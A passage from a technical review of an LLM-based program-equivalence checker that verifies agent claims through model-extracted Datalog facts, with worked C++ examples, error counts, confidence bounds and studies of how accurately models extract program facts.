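| `varMap(x, f1, l1, y, f2, l2)` | x in one program plays the role of y in the other |
| `entryMap`, `exitMap` | These lines are matching starting points, or matching exits |

Constants count as variables that receive their values on line 0, before the program starts. Sistla and colleagues also split long expressions beforehand, so that `x = a + b + c` becomes `x_tmp = a + b` followed by `x = x_tmp + c`. Every operation then has one or two operands and fits the vocabulary.

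An ordinary program can derive `flow` facts from the code. Soufflé's *Introduction to Datalog* does something very similar with two rules, shown here with more descriptive names:

```
reaches(d, u) :- makes(u, d).
reaches(d, v) :- next(u, v), reaches(d, u), !overwrites(u, d).
```

Here d is an assignment, and u and v are points in the program. An assignment reaches the point where it occurs. It also reaches v if execution can pass from u to v, the assignment reaches u, and u doesn't overwrite the variable. The exclamation mark means "not". The negated condition accounts for reassignment, which the `isUnsafe` rule shown earlier ignored.

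These rules need a map of which program points can follow which others, and a tool normally builds it by parsing the code. The formalizer instead reads the snippet and writes the `flow` facts directly. The method therefore works on fragments without a build set-up, but it relies on a model's reading of the code instead of a mechanical calculation.

The vocabulary resembles a program dependence graph, in which `flow` and `controldep` facts serve as the edges. It differs in one respect that matters for equivalence. One of the examples in the formalizer's instructions has this shape:

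```
x = 1
if (val1) x = 2
if (val2) x = 3
y = x
```

If `val1` and `val2` are both true, y is 3. Swapping the two `if` lines makes y 2. But in both versions the same three assignments can reach y, and each conditional assignment depends on the same test. Horwitz and Reps add a kind of edge that records the order of two assignments that reach the same statement, so that programs like these have different graphs. Without some such information, the theorem that Horwitz and colleagues proved about matching graphs would fail. The formalizer's vocabulary has no predicate for this order, so the rules have to compare the line numbers in the facts to tell the two versions apart.

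### Functions known only by name

Data flow shows where values go, but not how the program computes them. In both `x = a - b` and `x = b - a`, a and b flow into x, but the results usually differ. Sistla and colleagues at first treated every complex expression and library call as an unknown function that might return anything. This was safe, but the checker had to treat programs containing such expressions as non-equivalent by default, which rules out most real code.

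The final design keeps the functions unknown but records their names and arguments. The expression `a - b` becomes a `binaryFun` fact with the operator "-" as the name and the operands a and b as the arguments. Two results are equivalent if the function names are the same and the corresponding arguments are equivalent. The rule treats a call such as `malloc(n)` the same way, with "malloc" as the name.

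The rule correctly treats `a - b` and `b - a` as different. As stated, though, it includes no laws of arithmetic, so it also rejects `b + a` as a replacement for `a + b`. In the Django example, one patch called `format` and the other used the `%` operator. A checker of this kind would correctly reject that pair, but it would do so because the names differ, not because Django defines its own `format`. It would also reject the pair if the call had gone to Python's built-in function and the patches had behaved the same.

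Matching by name also assumes that the same call with the same arguments returns the same result. A function that changes something each time it runs violates this assumption. For example, take a queue `q` and a function `next` that removes its first item:

```
Program 1:  a = next(q)        Program 2:  b = next(q)
            b = next(q)                    a = next(q)
```

The variable `a` holds the first item in one program and the second item in the other. If the facts record only two calls to `next` on `q`, the programs look equivalent. The formalizer's instructions therefore require it to record side effects. If each call counts as a new definition of `q`, the second call receives a different `q` from the first, and the difference between the programs becomes visible. The rules cannot supply that definition if the model omits it.

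### The equivalence condition

Sistla and colleagues state the verification condition for equivalence as follows, with p₁ and p₂ for the two programs:

```
  for every x in p₁:  watchVar(x)  →  there is a y in p₂ with watchVar(y) ∧ equiv(x, y)
∧ for every y in p₂:  watchVar(y)  →  there is an x in p₁ with watchVar(x) ∧ equiv(x, y)
```

This is the watched-variable criterion described earlier, applied at the exit. Both directions are necessary because, with only the first line, the second program could set an extra watched variable and still pass. The condition assumes that both programs start in the same state and terminate normally, so it doesn't detect a rewrite that introduces an endless loop.

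Datalog has no direct way to write "for every", but it can express the same thing with negation. The Soufflé manual gives the example that an owner may renovate a building if the building is not on a heritage list. A building counts as not listed when no fact or rule puts it there. A check for unmatched variables in p₁ can use the same pattern:

```
matched(x)   :- watched1(x), watched2(y), equiv(x, y).
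unmatched(x) :- watched1(x), !matched(x).
```

The claim passes if `unmatched` and the corresponding list for p₂ are both empty. But if the formalizer omits all `watchVar` facts, both lists are empty and any two programs pass, so the verifier must also test whether the facts are sufficient before it gives an answer.

As the earlier example with the temporary variable `t` showed, this condition is stricter than equal observable output, because no caller can see a local variable after the function returns. Checking only the variables that matter to a caller avoids rejecting programs over differences in the others. However, the formalizer's instructions require the model to write the predicate, which they call `outputVar`, for every variable in the main function.

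The stricter condition implies equal observable output only if everything an outsider can observe ends up in a watched variable. Printed text does not automatically end up in one. Horwitz and Reps describe how to fix this in their own graphs by treating each output statement as an assignment that appends text to a variable called `output`. A formalizer could record printing the same way so that the check covers it.

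### Deciding which variables match

The condition requires only that some equivalent variable exist. If one program ends with `a = 1` and `b = 2`, and the other with `a = 2` and `b = 1`, every variable has the same value as some variable in the other program, but a caller that reads `a` gets a different answer. To rule this out, `equiv` must check that the variables correspond as well as that their values agree.

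Variables with the same name are the natural candidates to pair. For renamed variables, the formalizer writes a `varMap` fact. The example in its instructions pairs `x` in one program with `tx` in the other, where each is set to 1 and then assigned to `y`. An `exitMap` fact pairs the return points, which matters when a function can return from several places.

Tools that compare versions of a program have long needed this kind of correspondence. *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program* (Horwitz, 1990) separates changes in behaviour from changes in wording, such as a renamed variable. One option it considers is a special editor that tags each statement and keeps the tag when the programmer moves or edits it. Another is to compute the correspondence that minimizes the difference between the versions. Under the measure of difference the paper recommends,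 that problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. A language model can instead guess the correspondence quickly. The rules should use the guess only to choose which variables to compare. If they took `varMap` as proof that two variables are equal, the formalizer would be assuming the conclusion.

Horwitz's algorithm also shows how a tool can decide equivalence from facts of this kind. It groups the statements of both programs by operator, then splits any group whose members receive values from different groups. A further pass splits groups whose members run under different conditions. Two statements still in the same group at the end produce the same sequence of values whenever both programs halt.

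Starting with large groups and splitting them is useful for loops. Suppose both programs contain `i = i + 1` inside a loop. The two counters are equal after one pass if they were equal before it. A rule that derives equality only from equalities already derived cannot show that the counters are equal, because it would need that same equality first. Horwitz's algorithm avoids this circularity by keeping the two counters together unless it finds a reason to separate them. Anyone who writes an `equiv` rule in Datalog has to deal with the same problem.

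Her algorithm also tolerates some restructuring. Consider these two versions:

```
Old:  x = 0                     New:  if (P) x = 1
      if (P) x = 1                    else   x = 0
      y = x                           y = x
```

The assignment `x = 0` always runs in the old version but depends on P in the new one. The algorithm marks that assignment as changed but determines that y receives the same value in both versions. A checker that only compared `controldep` facts for each assignment would reject the rewrite. However, the 1990 algorithm handles only a small language without procedures, arrays or pointers, and it builds its graph from the complete program.

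### Working through `foo` and `bar`

Sistla and colleagues illustrate their facts with two C++ snippets that differ only on line 6. Without types and braces, the first one reads:

```
line 1:  a = 0
line 2:  b = 2
line 3:  c = (a == b)
line 4:  d = 2
line 5:  if c is true:
line 6:      d = foo(a)        (the other program has bar in place of foo)
```

Line 7 holds only a closing brace, and the exit is on line 8. The formalizer writes several dozen facts for each program. These are the ones that matter most, without the file name:

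```
Both programs:
  flow("0", 1, "a", 1).
  flow("2", 2, "b", 2).
  binaryFun("==", "a", "b", 3).
  flow("2", 4, "d", 4).
  controldep("d", 6, "c", true, 5).
  flow("d", 4, "d", 8).
  flow("d", 6, "d", 8).
```

Program 1 only:
  unaryFun("foo", "a", 6).

Program 2 only:
  unaryFun("bar", "a", 6).
```

Two more facts, `entryMap("main", 0, "main", 0)` and `exitMap(8, 8)`, align the programs' starts and exits. Suppose the check watches all four variables.

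The variable a matches because the constant 0 flows into it in both programs, and b matches because the constant 2 does. Both programs compute c by applying `==` to a and b. Since these operands match, c matches too.

Two assignments to d can reach the exit. Line 4 assigns it the constant 2 in both programs. Line 6 assigns it a value only if c is true in both programs, but that value comes from `foo` in one and from `bar` in the other. Because the names differ, the rules can't establish that the results are equal. d therefore has no counterpart, and the checker reports that the programs are not equivalent. If d were not watched, the same facts would satisfy the condition.

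The two snippets are in fact equivalent. Since a is 0 and b is 2, c is always false, so line 6 never runs and d is 2 at the exit in both programs. The rejection is therefore false even by the checker's own standard of equal final variables. The rules miss this because they treat `==` as a name and never evaluate 0 == 2. A compiler that replaces constant expressions with their values would detect that the branch is dead.

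If `a` were an input instead of the constant 0, line 6 could run, and the rejection would be correct unless `foo` and `bar` returned the same value. The checker gives the same answer in all these cases. Its "not equivalent" means that the facts don't establish equivalence, and it doesn't supply an input on which the programs differ. If the analyzer also answered "not equivalent", their agreement is weak evidence that the programs differ. An answer of "equivalent" is stronger, provided the facts are true and the rules are sound.

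### Calling the formalizer again

A single call to the formalizer tends to omit facts as the code becomes more complicated. Sistla and colleagues found that the missing facts were mostly bookkeeping that the rules require but an explanation of equivalence would not normally include. Sometimes the model wrote no `watchVar` facts, and sometimes it named the watched variables but omitted the `use` and `flow` facts that connect each of them to the exit.

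Their remedy is to call the formalizer repeatedly:

1. The formalizer receives the code and writes an initial set of facts.
2. It receives the code again, together with all the facts so far, and decides whether they are enough to answer the equivalence question.
3. If they are not, it writes the facts it thinks are missing, using the same fixed vocabulary, and the system adds them to the set.
4. The process stops when the model judges the set sufficient and adds nothing new, or after five calls.

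Soufflé then runs on the combined set. It also checks whether the facts are sufficient and returns "inconclusive" if they are not, so the model's judgement that it has finished is not final.

In the trial, Sistla and colleagues ran the formalizer three times on each of the 20 pairs. When each run used a single call, seven pairs had at least one run with missing facts and an inconclusive result. When each run used repeated calls, every run produced all the facts the rules required, and the verifier's answers were the same across the three runs.

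Repeating the extraction had also helped with uninitialised variables. Combining the results of five runs raised the number of explanations that the verifier could confirm from 18 to 36, out of 88 that a person had judged valid. That experiment used an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the equivalence trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For the uninitialised-variable task, Sistla and colleagues argue that combining runs is sound "for all practical purposes", because each run only adds missing facts and the formal checks catch inconsistencies. This overstates the case, because the checks can miss a false fact that is consistent with the others. The task's condition needs only one path from an uninitialised variable to a use, so a single invented `flow` fact can complete the path and turn "DON'T KNOW" into "YES".

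An extra fact can make the equivalence check harder or easier to pass. Another `watchVar` fact adds a requirement, while a `binaryFun` fact with the wrong operator can make two different computations match. The procedure only adds facts, so a later call can supply a missing fact but can't remove a wrong one.

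## How many false claims the Datalog check caught, and how many true ones it rejected

In the 20-pair trial by Sistla and colleagues, the Datalog check contradicted six of the agent's eight wrong answers. A program that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six, so we also need to count the true claims the check rejected.

### The 20 pairs

Twelve pairs come from *CRQBench* (Dinella, Chandra and Maniatis, 2024), a benchmark of 100 questions about C++ code drawn from code review comments on GitHub. Of these, 46 ask whether a change would affect behaviour. A person worked out each answer from the repository, the edit and the developers' replies, without a formal tool to confirm it, so some labels may be wrong. When Dinella and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question with only the surrounding function, it answered 32 of the 46 correctly. It made 35 errors across all 100 questions,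 25 of them because of missing context, such as the body of a called function.

Seven pairs come from adapting C code to `-fbounds-safety`, an extension of C that prevents access beyond the end of an array. Programmers who adopt it must add annotations and sometimes reorder statements, and they need to know the program still behaves the same. Sistla and colleagues wrote the last pair, based on an everyday task.

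All 20 pairs were picked by hand. Fifteen were chosen because the analysis could capture everything relevant about the code, and the checker was right on all of them. It was wrong on the other five, all from CRQBench, where either the predicates were too imprecise or the agent had not fetched enough code. The checker's overall score therefore depends heavily on how many pairs of each kind were included. On the 12 CRQBench pairs, which are the closest to ordinary code review, it was right on seven.

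Combining the paper's separate tables gives the full result:

| Correct answer | Agent's answer | Pairs | Checker accepted | Checker rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not equivalent | Equivalent | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The checker rejected all 12 non-equivalent pairs. Of the eight equivalent pairs, it accepted three and rejected five. (The paper's text says that the agent was right on 12 of the 15 pairs in the larger group. Its tables show nine, which is the only number consistent with eight wrong answers overall.)

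### Compared with always answering "not equivalent"

The agent claimed equivalence 12 times and was right half the time. The table compares three ways of handling those 12 claims, and the number of correct verdicts each gives on all 20 pairs:

| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the agent | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 12 of 20 |
| Use the checker's verdict | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 15 of 20 |
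| Always answer "not equivalent" | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 20 |

The checker did better than always answering "not equivalent" only in accepting three true claims. A reviewer who would otherwise have examined all 12 claims could skip those three without letting a false claim through.

The check missed two wrong answers. In both, the agent said "not equivalent" about a pair of programs that are equivalent. The checker could have caught these errors by proving the programs equivalent, but it lacked the facts to do so, and rejecting the pairs only repeated the agent's mistake. The check is therefore useful mainly against false claims of equivalence.

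The checker's usefulness depends on how often the model is right, because as models improve, true claims make up more of what it rejects. In the trial, six of the nine rejected claims were false. Suppose a better model makes 100 equivalence claims, 90 of them true, and the checker again accepts half the true claims and rejects every false one. It then rejects 45 true claims and 10 false ones, so the reviewer has to look through 55 rejections to find 10 real problems.

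### What such small numbers can establish

The six false claims and the three acceptances are too few to give precise rates. If the checker rejects a fraction p of false claims, the chance that it rejects six out of six is p⁶. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.61, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 61%. All three acceptances were correct, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of 37% on the share of accepted claims that are true, which is the rate a developer needs when planning to merge whatever the checker accepts.

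The usual error bars would hide this uncertainty. The standard formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when every case succeeds, which would imply after six successes that the checker never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using that formula for small evaluations of language models. One alternative they recommend, a Bayesian method that initially treats all rates as equally likely, gives lower bounds of about 65% and 47% here. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results, has the same weakness as the standard formula, because every resample of six successes is also six successes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that with 15 yes-or-no results, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 69% of the time.

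Chance could also explain the three acceptances. If a checker accepted three of the agent's 12 claims at random, all three would be true one time in 11.

The bounds understate the uncertainty about the checker's performance on other code, because the calculations wrongly treat the pairs as a random sample of independent cases. Sistla and colleagues selected most of the pairs to suit the analysis. The seven bounds-safety pairs involve similar rewrites, so the checker may tend to succeed or fail on all of them together. Repeated runs of the formalizer add no new pairs.

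### What the rejections were based on

Sistla and colleagues describe three of the six catches in detail. In at least one, the check rejected the claim because of the actual difference between the two programs, and in at least one other, because of a default that would also have rejected a harmless change.

**`has_value` and `IsEmpty`.** The rewrite replaces one test for missing data with another:

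```
Old:  has_value = session_input.has_value()
      if (has_value) status.check = 0

New:  is_empty = IsEmpty(session_input)
      if (!is_empty) status.check = 0
```

The agent assumed that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty` are opposites, but `has_value()` returns a stored flag, while `IsEmpty` tests whether `ByteSizeLong()`, the size of the message when converted to bytes, is zero. Both can be true of the same message in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data. Its *Application Note* explains that a program can record whether a field is present separately from what the field contains. Baidakou (2021), in *How to serialize empty message in protobuf-3 in C++?*, describes an existing message with no fields, for which `ByteSizeLong()` returns zero. Given a message that is present but empty, the old program sets `status.check` and the new one doesn't.

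The checker rejected the claim only because the function names differ. It would also have rejected the claim if `IsEmpty` had returned the opposite of the flag, when the claim would have been true. Rejecting by default was still useful, because the agent kept calling the programs equivalent even after Sistla and colleagues showed it both function bodies.

**The moved assignment.** One of the bounds-safety rewrites changes when a function records the size of a cache. In condensed form, with `cache_size` equal to `1 << size`, or 2 to the power of `size`:

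```
Old:  cache->arr = malloc(...)
      if (cache->arr == NULL) return 0
      cache->size = size
      return 1

New:  cache->size = cache_size
      cache->arr = malloc(...)
      if (cache->arr == NULL) return 0
      return 1
```

The test for `NULL` had to move because, according to LLVM's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety*, the compiler requires a program to update a pointer and its count side by side, with no branch between them. As a result, if `malloc` fails, the old function leaves `cache->size` unchanged but the new one has already overwritten it. The agent assumed that the caller would handle this and judged the programs equivalent.

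Here the check rejected the claim because of the real difference. The old assignment has a `controldep` fact linking it to the test for `NULL`, and the new one doesn't. The difference matters only if a caller reads `cache->size` after a failure, which the facts don't cover. The published listing also contains a difference that Sistla and colleagues don't discuss. When `size` is 4, the old version stores 4 and the new one stores 16, so unless the listing contains a mistake, the programs differ even when `malloc` succeeds.

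In the pair that Sistla and colleagues wrote themselves, the old loop continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`, and the new loop swaps the conditions to `i < len && str[i] != 0`. C++ evaluates `&&` from left to right and stops at the first false condition. When `i` reaches `len`, the old loop therefore reads `str[len]` before it checks the limit, while the new loop stops without reading it. If the array holds exactly `len` non-zero characters, the old loop reads past the end of the array.

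The agent argued that `str[len]` is always zero, which is true of a properly terminated C string but not of every array. The checker detected the changed order through the `controldep` facts, so this rejection also had a real basis. However, the facts don't include the array's length, and the checker would reject the same swap for a properly terminated string, where it is harmless.

Sistla and colleagues attribute three of the false rejections to imprecise predicates and two to code that the agent didn't retrieve, and they give an example of each.

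The old program uses a `switch` statement to choose what to do when `checker` is `A`, `B` or anything else, and the new one uses a chain of `if`–`else` statements. Every case in the `switch` returns except the default, which continues to the code below. The agent correctly claimed that the programs are equivalent. The formalizer recorded that an action depends on the line `case B`, but it recorded the use of `checker` on the `switch` line above. No fact connected the two lines, so the rules could not derive that `case B` tests the same thing as `checker == B`, and the check rejected the claim purely by default.

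The old program calls `fetcher.value()->Fetch(request)` and the new one calls `fetcher->Fetch(request)`. According to Sistla and colleagues, the two are equivalent, but the agent didn't retrieve the body of `value()` and answered "not equivalent". The checker also rejected the pair, because one program contains a call that the other lacks.

That label may be correct only if `fetcher` always holds a value at this point. The listing doesn't show the type of `fetcher`, but one likely candidate is `StatusOr`, a type from Google's Abseil library that holds either a value or an error. Sheely (2020), in *Tip of the Week #181*, explains that `value()` checks that a value is present before accessing it, whereas `->` doesn't check. If `fetcher` holds an error, `value()` throws an exception or crashes the program, depending on how the developer compiled it, while the result of `->` is undefined. Unless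 earlier code guarantees that a value is present, the agent's "not equivalent" would therefore be correct, and the new program would not even be a refinement of the old one.

### Reducing false rejections with richer facts

Richer predicates and rules would let the checker accept more true claims, but each addition relies on a new assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the checker can accept a false claim it would have rejected before.

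For the `switch` example, a tool could convert every `switch` into a chain of `if` statements before passing the code to the formalizer. Sistla and colleagues already split long expressions in a similar way. The conversion must preserve fall-through, the C++ rule that execution continues into the next case unless something stops it. If a programmer deletes `return "A1"` from the `A` case, the program performs the actions for both `A` and `B` and returns `"B1"`. A converter that ignored fall-through would treat the program as performing only the action for `A`, and the checker could then accept an `if` version that behaves differently.

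Laws of arithmetic and logic carry a similar risk. A rule that `a + b` equals `b + a` would prevent many pointless rejections of integer code. But in C++, `+` also joins strings, where order matters, so the rule would need the types of its operands, which the current predicates don't record. A similar rule for `&&` would be correct for two plain Boolean variables. But if the checker applied it to the swapped loop conditions, it would treat the two tests as identical and could accept a false claim that it now catches. A safe rule would have to require that evaluating either side can't fail or change anything, and the formalizer would have to supply those facts.

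The `value()` example needs a predicate stating that a value is present at a given line, and a rule that treats `value()` and `->` as the same when that predicate holds. Existing tools such as LLVM's *abseil-unchecked-statusor-access* check can help establish that the value is present. This check flags code that uses a `StatusOr` without first testing it, and counts an access as safe only if code in the same function ensures that the value is present on every path. Getting the fact from a tool like this would be more reliable than asking a model for it, but some true claims would still fail because the LLVM check doesn't account for guarantees made by the calling function.

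A rule that suits one checker can be wrong for another. LLVM's check treats `value()` and `->` as equivalent everywhere, despite what its documentation calls "subtle differences". This is cautious for LLVM's purpose, because the check warns about both when the program hasn't tested for a value. An equivalence checker that used the same rule without requiring the fact that a value is present would accept a rewrite that replaces a defined crash with undefined behaviour.

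Repeated function calls need similar care, because the Datalog rule relies on the formalizer to record their side effects. LLVM assumes that two calls to the same function return the same value only if the function is an accessor marked `const` and the program calls no non-`const` function in between. An equivalence checker could accept repeated calls under the same restriction. The restriction is still a heuristic, since a function marked `const` can return a different value each time, for example by reading a clock.

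Another option is to replace unknown functions with their code. *PASDA* (Glock, Pichler and Pinzger, 2023) describes an earlier tool, ARDiff, that does this gradually. ARDiff first treats code that both versions share as unknown functions. If it can't reach a proof, it restores the code of one of them and tries again. It decides more cases than a predecessor that leaves the functions unknown, but it takes longer. PASDA builds on the same idea. On 141 pairs of Java programs, it gave the correct answer for between 61% and 74%, with time limits from ten seconds to an hour.

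ARDiff and PASDA analyse the restored code mechanically, whereas in the Datalog method a model would have to describe each added function body in facts, which creates more opportunities for error. The agent's failure on `has_value` and `IsEmpty` shows that having the bodies is not always enough. A predicate that let the formalizer declare two functions equivalent would have allowed the same mistake, and the rules could not have detected it.

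Reporting undecided pairs separately would carry no such risk. Glock and colleagues distinguish pairs that their tool has proved non-equivalent from pairs that it could not decide. For undecided pairs, the tool can add a best guess, such as "maybe equivalent". Those guesses were right for 70–75% of the equivalent pairs and 55–85% of the non-equivalent ones, depending on the time limit, so they are hints at most. If the Datalog checker made the same distinction, it would report the `switch` pair as undecided instead of "not equivalent". It would also report the `has_value` pair as undecided, because different names don't prove that two functions behave differently. A developer would still have to review both pairs, but would know that the checker had found no evidence of a difference.

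### The limits that Sistla and colleagues acknowledge

Sistla and colleagues point out that using a language model doesn't make program equivalence decidable. They call the verifier sound but incomplete, and say the overall system still produces false positives and false negatives. For the two wrong answers that the check missed, they suggest better prompts or a stronger model, so that the agent retrieves the code it needs. For the other false rejections, they suggest a richer vocabulary of predicates. They also propose using a more powerful verifier for questions that are too hard for Datalog.

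Two further proposals are to ask the model to revise its explanation when verification fails, and to train models to write explanations that are easier to verify. Either could reduce false rejections, for example if the model adds the fact that connects `case B` to `checker`. But a model can also make a failed check pass by adding a false fact. If it recorded `IsEmpty` as the exact opposite of `has_value`, the rules could accept that false claim. Soufflé cannot distinguish the true fact from the false one because it never compares the facts with the code.

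## How accurate the extracted program facts are

Soufflé reads only the extracted facts, not the code, so the Datalog checker is sound only if those facts are correct and complete for both programs. A single wrong or missing fact can make the checker accept a false claim of equivalence or reject a true one.

Take this function, which returns the size of a box:

```
line 1:  width = w
line 2:  height = h
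line 3:  if (half) width = w / 2
line 4:  return (width, height)
```

Suppose the check tracks `width` and `height` at line 4. The complete facts are that the assignments on lines 1 and 3 can both reach `width` at line 4, the assignment on line 2 reaches `height`, and line 3 divides `w` by 2 only if `half` is true. The table shows what happens when the formalizer makes a mistake while comparing this function with a rewritten version.

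| Rewritten version | Mistake in the facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Line 3 missing for the copy | False rejection |
| Exact copy | Line 3 of the copy recorded as `w / 3` | False rejection |
| Line 3 divides by 3 | Line 3 missing for both programs | False acceptance |
| Line 3 divides by 3 | Line 3 recorded as `w / 2` for both programs | False acceptance |
| Line 3 deleted | Line 3 missing for the original | False acceptance |
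| `width` and `height` swapped on lines 1 to 3 only | `varMap` pairs `width` with `height` | False acceptance |

A fact missing on one side usually makes two equivalent programs look different, which wastes some of a reviewer's time. The dangerous mistakes make two different programs look alike. This happens when line 3 is missing from the facts for both programs, or from the facts for the original alone when the rewrite has deleted it. In the example with swapped names, the rewrite returns the height first because line 4 did not change. If a `varMap` fact treats the swap as a harmless renaming, it pairs every watched variable with one that has the same value, so the check wrongly passes.

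Soufflé's test for sufficient facts would not help here, because in every case each watched variable still has an assignment that reaches the exit.

The worked examples in the formalizer's instructions, which Sistla and colleagues published, contain mistakes. One example has the assignment `x = 3` on line 6 but records its value as flowing from line 5. Another represents `x = malloc(a)` as `malloc` applied to `x` instead of `a`, so `x = malloc(b)` would produce the same `unaryFun` fact, though other facts about where `a` and `b` flow could still separate the two. A third labels a fact about the second program as belonging to the first. A model that follows these examples could reproduce any of their mistakes.

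### The check that nobody ran

Checking the first implication, that the agent's claims are true of the code, requires a second source of facts. Sistla and colleagues suggest CodeQL, a tool for querying a codebase like a database.

Testing whether each fact is true would catch `w / 3` recorded as `w / 2`, but not omissions. When the formalizer leaves line 3 out of both programs, every remaining fact is true, since `w` can reach `width` at line 4. The first implication holds and the rules accept the facts, yet the programs differ. Datalog treats missing facts as false, so the rules derive that no other assignment reaches the exit.

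The comparison therefore has to check that all of the model's facts appear in a reliable list and that the model missed no relevant facts from that list. But a tool that can produce such a list could supply the facts itself. The model would then only have to find the relevant code and suggest which variables correspond.

### Whether adding facts is safe

Most of the evidence that repeated extraction helps comes from the uninitialised-variable experiment. Sistla and colleagues picked 20 bugs at random from reports on internal projects. A sanitizer, which monitors a program as it runs, had already detected each bug, so the experiment tested only whether the agent explained it correctly. The agent explained each bug five times, and a person judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid.

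| Formalizer | Valid explanations confirmed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one pass | 18 of 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five passes combined | 36 of 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one pass | 27 of 88 |

The 36 confirmed explanations cover 13 of the 20 bugs, the figure Sistla and colleagues report in their abstract. A bug counts as covered if the verifier confirmed at least one of its explanations. After five passes, the verifier still could not confirm 52 valid explanations. Most of the single-pass failures came from the formalizer, which left out facts that were in both the explanation and the extracted trace.

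Sistla and colleagues rely on the formal checks to catch any false fact that an extra pass adds. But the vocabulary has no way to express that a value doesn't flow from one place to another, so no other fact can conflict with an invented `flow` fact.

The published example of a trace shows how much can depend on one fact. Shortened, the important facts are:

```
uninitialized("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375).
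flow("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375, "buffer", "stream_encoder.c", 2538).
uses("buffer", "stream_encoder.c", 2538).
```

These three facts satisfy the verification condition. The second connects two files in one step and requires no record of the calls in between. If it were false, the verifier would still return "YES".

The condition for this task contains no negation, so no later fact can turn a "YES" back into "DON'T KNOW". Combining passes therefore adds false confirmations as well as true ones. If each pass independently had a 2% chance of producing a false fact that completes a path, the chance that at least one of five passes would do so is almost 10%. Two passes could also each contribute half of a false path that neither completes alone. Keeping only facts that appear in most passes would remove many of the rare false ones, but it would also discard true facts that only one pass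 found, which are the reason for repeating the extraction.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring, because in the single-pass run the verifier answered "DON'T KNOW" to all 12 invalid explanations. But with only 12 cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the rate at which it withholds confirmation from invalid explanations is about 78%, and that calculation treats repeated explanations of the same bug as independent. The human judge assessed the explanations and not the facts, so a valid explanation confirmed through a false `flow` fact would count as a success.

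In the equivalence trial, repeated calls eliminated the inconclusive runs that had affected seven of the 20 pairs. This is good evidence that repetition fills gaps that the rules can detect, but little evidence that it fixes omissions they can't detect, like the missing line 3. Agreement between the three runs on each pair doesn't show that the extracted facts are accurate either, because a model can misread the same line in the same way every time.

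### How well models extract facts

Measuring how often a model's facts are true and complete requires a reference to compare them with. Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, made this comparison for three kinds of program structure in Java and C/C++: syntax trees, which show how expressions and statements nest; call graphs, which show which functions call which; and data-flow graphs, which show where values go. They took the reference answers from existing tools: srcML, Doxygen and Joern.

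The tests covered two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini, and two open models trained for each task. The prompts for the commercial models included one worked example. For the trees, the score is the textual similarity between the model's answer and the reference. For the graphs, it is the number of edges that appear in both the answer and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either. A perfect score is 1.

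| Task | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | CodeLlama, trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax trees, Java | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Syntax trees, C/C++ | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Call graphs, Java | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Call graphs, C/C++ | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Data flow, Java | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Data flow, C/C++ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The commercial models did worst on data flow, which is what an equivalence checker needs most. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made little difference. Training helped a great deal on Java call graphs, but even there CodeLlama got the entire graph right only 22% of the time. An equivalence check needs the entire graph to be right, because one missing edge can hide the difference between two programs.

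The models also reported structure that wasn't in the code. In the Java reference graphs, three functions had call cycles, where a function calls itself directly or through others. Without a worked example, GPT-4o mini produced cycles for 1,510 functions. In a C example, CodeLlama recorded a data flow from `lock->owner = NULL` to the next statement, `PR_Unlock(lock->lock)`, although the call reads a different field. It seems to have treated statement order as data flow.

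These scores probably understate what models can do. Su and McMillan used simple prompts and no reasoning models, and acknowledge that the results may not apply to agents. Their reference graphs also have gaps. They cite GPT's edge from `prepareCell` to `prepareRow` as extra, but the printed code of `prepareCell` does call `prepareRow`. In the same example, GPT did miss the call from `setHorizontalAlignment` to `prepareCell`.

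A more favourable result comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*. Their system helps a model write a new function by finding existing functions in the repository that it may need. It explores the repository one function at a time. At each step a model reads the function's source and the import statements of its file, and lists the functions it depends on. When they checked 60 of these steps by hand, the model had found all the dependencies for 93.22% of the functions. (That percentage matches 55 of 59, but no whole number out of 60.)

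The task was easier than extracting facts for an equivalence check. The model only had to name the functions that each function calls, not trace the flow of values or identify the conditions under which each call happens. About 40% of the functions had fewer than five dependencies, and only one had more than ten. Errors tended to occur in functions that were long or had many dependencies.

Liu and colleagues also filter the model's answers before counting. They search the repository for a function with each name the model gives, and discard any name they do not find. This removes invented functions and most calls to standard libraries. The filter takes little work and partly supplies the missing first implication, but it confirms only that a function with that name exists, not that the code calls it. In the Django example, where the file defines its own `format`, the filter would keep that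 function as a dependency even if the code actually called Python's built-in `format`.

A missed dependency matters less in their setting, because the model can often write the new function without it. But an equivalence check may need the model to get every function in the relevant code right. If a model gets each function right 93.22% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every function right in a set of ten about half the time.

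### Translating whole programs

Other researchers ask a model for a complete formal description that a tool can run. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) had eight open models translate 400 short Python programs into TLA+, a language that describes a program as a set of states and the steps between them. They first removed or rewrote programs that used features such as classes, recursion and most libraries. The tests for each program became assertions, and a model checker called TLC explored the states to check whether the assertions held.

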